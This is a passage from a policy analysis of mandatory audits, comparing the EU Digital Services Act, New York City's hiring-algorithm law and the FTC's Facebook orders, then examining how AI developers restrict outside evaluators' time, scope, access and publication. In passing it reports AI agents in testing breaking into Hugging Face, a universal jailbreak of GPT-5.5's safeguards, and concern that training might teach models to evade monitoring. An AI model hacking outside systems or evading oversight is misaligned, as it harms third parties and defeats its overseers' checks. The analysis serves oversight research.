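Until the first Illinois reports appear, the best evidence about compulsory audits of software companies comes from three older sets of rules. The European Union requires a yearly audit of the largest online platforms. New York City requires employers to have some hiring algorithms audited for bias. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, ordered Facebook to have an outside assessor review its privacy program every two years. Like AI safety auditors, these auditors examined complicated private systems against vague standards for a paying client, although none of their audits concerned catastrophic risk.

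### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reserves its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines that about a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, these companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections and human rights. Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

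The article covers all five parts of an engagement duty. The company must help its auditor work effectively and on time, including by giving access to all relevant data and premises and answering oral and written questions. It may not hamper, unduly influence or undermine the audit. The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, if the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. If the auditor couldn't examine something, it must explain why in its report.

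The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem. Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act expressly requires companies to justify rejecting a recommendation. The company must publish both the audit report and the implementation report, though it may redact sensitive material.

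The European Commission added technical rules for audits in a delegated regulation under the Act. Auditors can gather evidence from interviews and tests as well as documents. The auditor first assesses the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about each obligation, then chooses its methods accordingly. A company may hire several auditors if the work needs special expertise, for instance in algorithms. It must tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

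While the Commission was drafting these rules, CCIA Europe (2023), a technology trade association, asked it to confirm that companies could choose exactly how to address a recommendation. It also proposed limiting the first audits to duties where compliance is a yes-or-no question, until regulators and courts had interpreted the vaguer ones. The first audits soon showed that the concern about vagueness was reasonable, but the proposal would have postponed any audit of how companies handle systemic risk, the main concern of the special rules for large platforms.

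### Results of the first two rounds

Nineteen services published audit reports under the Digital Services Act in late 2024, and 23 published them a year later. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. The auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

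Most of these companies failed on only a few points. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72 to 79 percent between the two rounds, and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. The most common failure was not promptly telling people who reported content what the platform had decided and how they could challenge it. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43 percent of the 2025 reports.

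KPMG audits platforms under the Act, so it has some interest in showing that the system works. Its figures also don't establish that violations nearly halved. The three shares add up to 100 percent in each year, so they appear to leave out every obligation on which an auditor gave no opinion, and the 2025 figures include four services that had not been audited before. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, perhaps partly because of how KPMG counted them. Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the Act, and KPMG applied each grade to every obligation in that article, so one bad grade could count several times.

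The first audit reports from the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX were due in 2025, but neither service had published one by December. The public record doesn't show whether they had failed to complete the audits or had completed them without publishing the reports.

### Definitions written by the platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to act "promptly" in some situations and to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content. Someone has to define those words before an auditor can check compliance. Daniel Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected the auditors to do this. But EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, mostly copied the text of the Act as its criterion and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded opinions on legal interpretation.

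Facebook had decided, for example, that handling a user's complaint "without undue delay" meant within 72 hours. It treated seven violations in a year as "frequently", and responded to them with a 24-hour block limited to certain countries. Holznagel found no instance of EY explaining that one of Facebook's definitions was inadequate. EY also did not mention a complaint from campaign groups that Facebook failed to remember when a user chose to see posts without profiling, an option the Act requires.

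EY's restraint is partly defensible. Accountants aren't judges, and auditors who each interpreted the Act for themselves would hold companies to different standards. The delegated regulation also required auditors to take the company's benchmarks into account. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective, but argues that open disagreement would help clarify what the Act requires. His argument seems stronger, because an auditor that adopts the company's definitions ends up checking the company against its own standards. The Illinois audit has a similar weakness because it relies on the developer's framework. In Europe, the weakness arose even though legislators had told auditors to assess compliance with the law itself.

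Auditors also made limited use of their right of access. To check one duty, EY looked at a single report submitted through Facebook's reporting tool and confirmed that the sender got a receipt. Holznagel suggests sending many reports and measuring the response, as people had done under an earlier German law. EY, KPMG and Deloitte said they gave no assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, which choose what users see and are a main source of the risks that the Act addresses. In the 2025 round, KPMG counted no negative opinions on the articles about recommendation algorithms, but this offers limited reassurance because the auditors had not tested the algorithms thoroughly.

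On systemic risk, most auditors checked whether a company had documented a process. For example, at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess the risks of an important new feature, which companies must do before launching it (John Albert, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). They did not say whether a particular feature should already have been assessed, which would have required them to judge how dangerous it was. An AI auditor could likewise recommend a clearer policy on when to test models without asking whether last month's release needed a test.

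### Obligations under investigation

The largest gaps in the first round were in audits of companies the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Altogether, four platforms received no conclusion on their main duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The auditors said the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Their trade body, the European Contact Group, had recommended withholding conclusions in many such cases.

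Holznagel considers this unlawful, since nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a provision because a regulator is looking into it. The auditors' argument would also apply to any audit, because a regulator or a whistleblower may always hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. An auditor can deal with that by stating what its opinion is based on. Albert suspects that the firms really feared legal liability if the Commission later contradicted them. This is plausible, but the firms did not give that reason.

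These gaps arose even though the platforms gave auditors access. EY wrote that Facebook had set no limits on its work and had cooperated fully with requests related to the investigation. The failure therefore fell outside Facebook's duty to engage with its auditor. Article 37 places detailed duties on the platform but requires an auditor that declines to reach a conclusion only to explain why.

### X and its two auditors

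By contrast, FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, gave opinions even on the obligations involved in the proceedings that the Commission had opened against X in December 2023. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X said that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed but did not produce it.

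X may have breached its duty to give access by not providing that document. It either withheld the assessment or wrongly told its auditor that it existed, perhaps because one department believed another had written it. FTI's report does not show which of these happened.

X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. Article 37 requires a company to give reasons for such a refusal, and X's implementation report cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. These reasons had some merit, since redesigning a risk process twice would waste money. But they applied equally to every recommendation on systemic risk and addressed none of FTI's specific findings. X also didn't need to wait for the Commission to settle the law before providing an assessment it said it already had.

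For the next round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating. KPMG reports that BDO gave only positive opinions, some with comments, on the individual obligations it did grade, though its overall opinion was still negative because of the number of open investigations. A reader comparing these individual grades with the previous round's might conclude that X had improved greatly, when BDO had not graded the most disputed obligations.

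Albert thinks X chose an auditor that it could expect to stay silent. The documents show that FTI criticized X, that X refused its advice, and that X then hired a firm with a known policy of withholding opinions, but they don't show why X switched. Companies also change auditors over price and working relationships, and the Act does not require them to keep the same one. However, only one other company, the marketplace AliExpress, changed auditors between the first two rounds, which makes X's decision look less routine.

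### The Commission's response

The Commission does not seem to have pressed the auditors hard. One of its officials told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the auditors had carried out the first round "diligently" and that it was largely a success. He added that the Commission was still studying the reports and did not rule out regulatory action. Albert wrote that by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice of withholding opinions.

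The Commission has been more active against the platforms themselves. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, and it has since made preliminary findings about Temu's safeguards, as Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports. Neither fine concerned a company's treatment of its auditor. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), an investigation of X that the Commission opened in January 2026 covers auditing obligations. But the overview cites Article 42, which concerns public reporting, so this may not be a case about cooperation with auditors.

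Enforcement depends heavily on the Commission because, as Peers notes, courts have not yet decided whether private parties can sue platforms for breaching the Act. The Commission began gathering evidence for an evaluation of the Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) does not include audits in its list of topics.

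The third round of reports was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. In one of them, FTI found for the second year running that Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across the whole service, arguing that users would move to less safe sites and that checks would threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rejected this argument. They also found that most companies now compared their child-safety measures with guidelines the Commission had published in July 2025, while far fewer had done so a year earlier. Official guidelines give auditors an alternative to the company's own definitions. But they probably don't explain FTI's verdict on Pornhub, since FTI had reached the same verdict the previous year and had been equally willing to criticize X.

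ChatGPT will soon come under the same rules. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because it can search the web in response to a prompt. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the additional duties will apply from January 2027. OpenAI will then have to give an auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. These duties will concern the risks covered by the DSA, not OpenAI's own framework for catastrophic risks.

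The choice of systems to assess may matter as much as access to them. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users had the chatbot Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. She argues that X should have included Grok as either part of its service or a related system. An auditor could have criticized the omission, but one that started from X's own list of risks might never have noticed it.

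### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City, in practice, let companies decide whether its audit requirement applied to them. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

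The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer can therefore decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. It doesn't have to explain this decision publicly or report it to the city.

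In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job applicant's position. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 percent).

These figures don't show that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided, correctly or not, that the law didn't cover their tools. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't prove either compliance or a violation. For a regulator, this is worse than a high rate of proven violations, because it can't tell which employers to investigate first.

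Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be partly because employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them. An employer that got a bad result could stop using the tool, decide that the law had never applied or keep the report to itself. Only dropping the tool would help applicants. The tools may also have been fair, so the pattern is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that employers hid bad results.

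Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every published audit they could find, which came to 116 by early November 2024. They reported in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that they had great difficulty finding the documents and extracting their data. That is a small number of audits for a city with so many employers, although nobody knows how many of them use such tools.

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor of government bodies, then audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in his December 2025 audit he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints and reviewed compliance. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17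 potential violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. Officials had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, which is what an employer trying to avoid the law would do.

The violations are called "potential" because the Comptroller did not prove that those companies had broken the law. But the difference between one and 17 suggests that a careful reviewer could find many cases. The city agreed to most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. That may improve enforcement, but it leaves the definition unchanged.

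Even employers covered by the law have no general duty to open their files to auditors or answer their questions, and they may keep using a tool that performs badly in an audit. Frontier AI developers would find it harder to escape coverage, because computing power and revenue are easier to check than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. But a developer would still be the first to calculate how much computing power it had used, and a regulator without its own records might have to trust that figure.

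### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about their privacy. The settlement order required the company to maintain a comprehensive privacy program and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Because the order named Facebook, the company could not avoid the assessments by classifying itself as exempt. The accounting firm PwC assessed the program and concluded in 2013, 2015 and 2017 that it was effective enough to give reasonable assurance.

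The 2017 assessment covered the two years to 11 February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through an outside app. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people. PwC (2018) nevertheless found that Facebook's controls had operated with "sufficient effectiveness" throughout the period. The public learned of this opinion in 2018, when the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request. 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook’s privacy protections a pass*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, noted that Facebook already knew about Cambridge Analytica when PwC finished its work.

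The wording of the opinion suggests how this could happen. PwC judged the controls "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", a statement in which the company described its own program. It also said it had not examined whether Facebook complied with privacy laws. PwC's report lists tests of individual controls and summarizes interviews with staff, but Facebook's description largely determined which controls PwC tested. If that description included no strong check on what outside apps did with data after receiving it, every control could pass while the data leaked.

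The redacted report does not show what Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. Facebook may have kept quiet, or PwC may have known and considered the matter outside the scope of its work. The documents establish that PwC gave a favorable opinion covering a period of serious misuse that Facebook knew about, but not that Facebook deceived PwC.

PwC had also recorded a warning years earlier. Facebook gave some makers of phones and other devices special access to users' data after they were certified. In its first assessment, delivered to the FTC in 2013, PwC noted that Facebook had given it little evidence of checking what those companies claimed during certification. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* argues that the FTC therefore can't say nobody warned it about possible misuse. PwC's overall opinion was still favorable, and officials who read only that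 opinion would not have learned of the gap. A law could require auditors to list such gaps beside the opinion, but the agency would still have to act on them.

### The later Facebook order

After the scandal, the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order that changed the assessor's job. The assessor must gather its own facts, take its own samples and run its own tests, and may not rely primarily on statements by Facebook's management. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not misrepresent anything to it. The assessor also reports directly to a privacy committee of Facebook's board, so its findings don't go only to executives.

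These changes closely match the weaknesses in the earlier assessments. The ban on misrepresentation is especially useful because a false statement to the assessor now breaches the order even if the FTC can't show that it harmed users. The word "primarily" leaves some room for argument, since an assessor has to take some of a company's statements on trust, but it would be much harder to defend basing an opinion on management's assertion, as PwC did.

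The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, which took effect in April 2020. Protiviti said it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, and it reported gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. In 2023 the FTC cited those findings when it proposed tighter restrictions on Facebook. This suggests that a better-designed duty produces a more informative report, but it is only one comparison. The assessor, the privacy program and the political pressure on Facebook had also changed, and any new assessor would have known what had happened to PwC's reputation.

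### Which gaps led to which failures

The table compares the duties. Some of the protection in the FTC's orders comes from rules about the assessor's work rather than duties on Facebook.

| Part of the duty | DSA, Article 37 | Local Law 144 | FTC order of 2012 | FTC order announced in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an auditor | Every year, for services the Commission designates | Every year, if the employer's tool fits the definition | Every two years | Every two years |
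| Give access | All relevant data and premises | No general duty | No express duty | Assessor must do its own fact-gathering and testing |
| Answer questions | Oral and written | No duty | No express duty | No misrepresentations to the assessor |
| Do not interfere | General ban on hampering or undue influence | No general ban | No general ban | FTC can approve or remove the assessor |
| Respond to findings | Written reply within a month, with reasons for refusals | Publish the results; no duty to change the tool | No duty to reply to the assessor | Assessor reports directly to a board committee |

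In New York, a stronger right of access for auditors would not have helped where an employer never hired one. The city could have required every large employer to file a short statement listing the tools it uses and why it considers them exempt. An employer could still have lied, but inspectors would have had a statement to check. The Commission designates platforms itself, so companies have less room to decide that the law doesn't cover them, though the Grok case shows that a company can still leave a system out of its own risk assessment.

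Facebook did hire an assessor, PwC, and let it interview staff. The assessment was weak mainly because PwC compared the company with a program that Facebook itself had described, and the lack of any express duty to be candid made this worse. Better access might have helped PwC discover the misuse. But if the misuse fell outside that program, PwC could have written the same opinion even if it had known about the misuse in full.

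The European experience is the most relevant to AI legislation, because Article 37 contains nearly everything that Illinois left out. The duty probably helped, since FTI could report that X had failed to produce a document, and X had to put its refusals in writing, where Albert and others could criticize them. But the Act let auditors borrow the companies' definitions and decline to give an opinion on the most disputed questions. It would help if legislators required auditors to reach a conclusion on the evidence available, and if the regulator published its own reading of the vaguest duties.

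The developer in the invented example would clearly have breached Article 37 by refusing interviews and written questions. It would also have owed a written explanation for each recommendation it rejected. But it could have given the same explanation for all six and hired a less demanding auditor the following year.

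## How can a developer limit what its auditor learns?

European law requires online platforms to give auditors access to their data and premises. Frontier AI developers have had no such duty and have set the terms of each examination by contract. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators working without uniform rules and in a weaker position than the companies they assess. Some evaluators now publish notes on the access they had, which are the best record of how a developer can limit what an outsider learns. Few of these notes give reason to suspect bad faith. But a restriction imposed in good faith can hide just as much, so a law has to address the restrictions themselves as well as the motives behind them.

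### Short testing windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a fair answer for tests that a computer can run and score, but less convincing for work in which a person has to notice something odd and investigate it.

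Time matters most when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction q of relevant tasks, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of running n trials without seeing the behavior is (1 − q)^n. A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once needs that figure to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

| How often the behavior occurs | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 500 trials |
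|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5% |

A tester with time for only 500 trials would probably miss a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, and would honestly report finding nothing. At 95% confidence, a clean result in 500 trials rules out only frequencies above about 1 in 167. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, it could still misbehave almost 6,000 times daily. Real trials often share prompts and settings, so they aren't fully independent, and testers usually need more of them than this calculation suggests.

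A limit on how fast the tester may use the model works much like a deadline. If each trial takes an hour and the developer allows 20 at once, 2,995 trials take just over six days, not counting the time needed to study the results. If the developer allows only ten at once, the trials take more than twelve days.

A statute could set a minimum number of days for testing, but any single minimum would be too long for a minor update and too short for a model that works alone for hours. A better rule would require the auditor to state in advance how many trials it needs to answer its question. The developer would then have to supply enough time and computing capacity for those trials, or the report would have to state how common a behavior could be without the auditor having seen it.

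### Late involvement

An auditor's review can come after the decision it might have informed, even when the auditor has plenty of time. In one section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. METR (2026) posted its review of that section on 8 May. In October, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage.

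Such reviews can't affect a release that has already happened, but they can still be useful. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and criticism of one round of tests can improve later ones. A law could bring the auditor in before release by tying its involvement to an event inside the company, such as the first internal use of a new model, instead of to a publication date. That would be closer to the English rule that consultation must begin at a formative stage.

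### Querying the model

METR (2026) had much more access than an ordinary customer when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model and a version without its usual guardrails. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering) and answered written questions about the company's practices.

METR still had access to the model through an interface, with some additional information. It wanted to know whether continued training might teach future models to avoid the company's monitoring. METR said traditional pre-release testing could not answer this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

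Developers generally defend limited access as suited to the task. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, recommends outside assessments that are secure and "fit-for-purpose", where appropriate. The principle is sensible, since someone measuring coding ability doesn't need the minutes of board meetings, but a developer can choose a question that can be answered with the access it prefers to give. A law could instead let the auditor set the question within its mandate and require the developer to provide whatever access the question needs. The statute should name models, monitoring systems and training records to avoid disputes over whether they count as "materials".

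### An unrepresentative version

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users of GPT-5.5 from getting help with cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards generally and not just for one request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every severe cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly test that final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

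The fix may well have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of it, even though the testers who had found the weakness were in the best position to check the repair. Testing the final version is possible in principle. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its earlier o3 model received both early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the final launch candidates.

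The law could require the developer to certify which version the auditor tested, list every later change to the model or its safeguards, and give the auditor a fixed period to test the launch configuration. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that each finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. The developer could still make an urgent repair after the audit, but it couldn't advertise the old result as applying to the new version.

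### Narrow scope at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of an outsider's access concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to study the agents' behavior. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026.

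The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, although the original plan was two days. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and a copy of the agents' message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. This access was generous compared with earlier outside testing, and METR praised OpenAI for it.

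The scope was much narrower than the access. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and their behavior, excluding the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its investigation and planned repairs. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, so another outsider examined some of the excluded topics, but as OpenAI's adviser.

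The researchers also couldn't query the main model, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution for a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented METR from rerunning the model in similar situations. METR considers such reruns part of a thorough investigation, according to The Decoder.

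For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR noted in its draft reports that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. Working from the first set, the researchers had thought until the third visit that a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name.

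An auditor should be able to widen the scope of its audit when the evidence leads beyond it, and its report should list the questions it asked to examine but couldn't. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act already requires disclosure of material limits on scope. Auditors should also design the search that selects their evidence, or at least check a random sample of the records it left out.

### Document flooding

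The larger set of transcripts created the opposite problem, since many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A transcript of one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

METR had AI agents do most of the reading, and they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The researchers overlooked some of these errors for a while and expected that others remained.

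OpenAI's auditors had asked for more data, and the company raised the rate at which they could use its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, so it was not trying to overwhelm them. A developer that did want to hide a damaging document could hand over the same volume of data without the extra capacity to analyze it.

A law could require the developer to provide an index, working search tools and an employee who can explain how the company compiled the files. A cap on the number of pages would be a poor remedy, because it would give the developer an excuse to leave things out. The most useful addition may be a signed list of the documents that the company's decision-makers relied on. The list would probably be short, since executives don't read 4,000 pages before approving a launch, and an auditor could start with it. Any deadline for the auditor should run from the day the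 developer delivers everything on that list.

### Limits on staff interviews

Access to staff has improved in some examinations. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025, it recorded that it had interviewed key employees, received written answers and seen an unredacted draft of an internal review. In March 2026, METR reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for that review and showed METR five passages that it withheld from the public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

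A developer can let an auditor interview employees but restrict what it publishes from those interviews. Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI models, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI says its procedures balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessment.

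Checking oral statements has some value, because an engineer may misremember or speculate about another team's work. But the rule is most restrictive when an employee contradicts the company's account and no document records what happened. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which reduces the harm. A better rule would give the company a few days to correct an employee's statement, then let the auditor publish both together.

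Employees also have to feel able to talk to auditors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and a company must be able to discipline people who leak secrets. But Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could discourage candor even if justified.

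METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. A statute could let the auditor choose whom to interview, with no manager or company lawyer in the room. It could also extend whistleblower protection to reports made to the auditor, which Illinois did not do. Employees would need a written rule about what they may share, so they know whether an honest answer could get them fired.

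### Legal privilege

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Reuters reported that Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR puts privileged information off limits. Developers have good reason to insist on this, because showing privileged documents to an outsider may let opponents demand them in a later lawsuit.

A company could withhold ordinary safety discussions from an auditor by sending them through its lawyers and claiming legal privilege. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers into routine business emails so that it could claim privilege over them. Google denied this. An AI developer could do the same with the records of a launch decision, and an auditor who never saw the records would find it hard to dispute the claim.

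Legal privilege generally protects legal advice but not the underlying facts. A law could therefore require the developer to give the auditor test results, incident facts and the reasons for safety decisions in a separate form, even if a lawyer had also received them. It could also require the developer to list each document it withholds, with the date, author, recipients and general subject, as parties to American lawsuits commonly do.

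### Confidentiality and review before publication

A non-disclosure agreement can prevent an auditor from reporting something important it has learned. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said both sides informally understood that OpenAI would review the post for confidential information and not for its conclusions, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

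METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check for accidental disclosures of intellectual property. It is less clear why a communications team had to be involved in that check. A legal right can also influence what an evaluator writes even if the company never uses it, though there is no sign of this in METR's account.

METR's private version of the Hugging Face report included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed METR to publish 30 of them verbatim, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers can still follow the argument but have to trust the paraphrases, which matters when they are judging what an agent intended.

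Terms had been more favorable in a pilot earlier that year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, says the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to include and is very informative, provided that the evaluator is free to say when redactions did remove something important.

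A statute could set standard terms for redacting and publishing an auditor's report. It would list the permitted grounds for redaction and give the developer perhaps ten working days to object, after which the auditor could publish. The auditor could always say that a redaction had weakened the evidence for a conclusion, and a regulator would receive the unredacted report.

### The British company auditor's rights

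Financial auditors in Britain don't have to negotiate most of this. Section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor access to its books and accounts at all times. The auditor may also require any officer or employee to provide the information or explanations that the auditor "thinks necessary". This duty also covers people who have left, if they held their position at the time the information concerns. Section 500 requires a British parent company to take all reasonable steps to obtain from its foreign subsidiaries what the auditor asks for.

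Section 501 makes these rights enforceable. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading, false or deceptive information commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Failing to answer promptly is a lesser offense with a maximum fine of £1,000, unless a prompt answer was not reasonably practicable. The auditor may also ask a court for an injunction. Privileged communications remain protected. Prosecutors can't use a person's answers against that person in a criminal case, unless the charge is misleading the auditor or withholding information.

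Two other sections cover information the auditor doesn't know to ask for. Section 418 usually requires the directors' report to state that each director knows of no relevant information that the auditor lacks. Section 498 requires an auditor that didn't get all the necessary information to say so in its own report.

In the invented example, the auditor found inconsistent test results on pages 900 and 3,100 but could ask nobody about them. Under rules like Britain's, the auditor could ask the engineer who ran the tests, and the engineer would have to answer. The £1,000 fine is trivial for a large company, but few employees would accept a criminal conviction to spare their employer an awkward question.

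An AI law couldn't simply copy the wording of company audit law, because "books, accounts and vouchers" would not cover a model or its training records. Strong access rights also achieve little if the auditor is not skeptical enough. In 2021 Britain's audit regulator fined Grant Thornton more than £2 million over its audits of Patisserie Valerie, a café chain whose accounts had greatly overstated its cash.

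### Assurance levels and AEF-1

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor had to rely on the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

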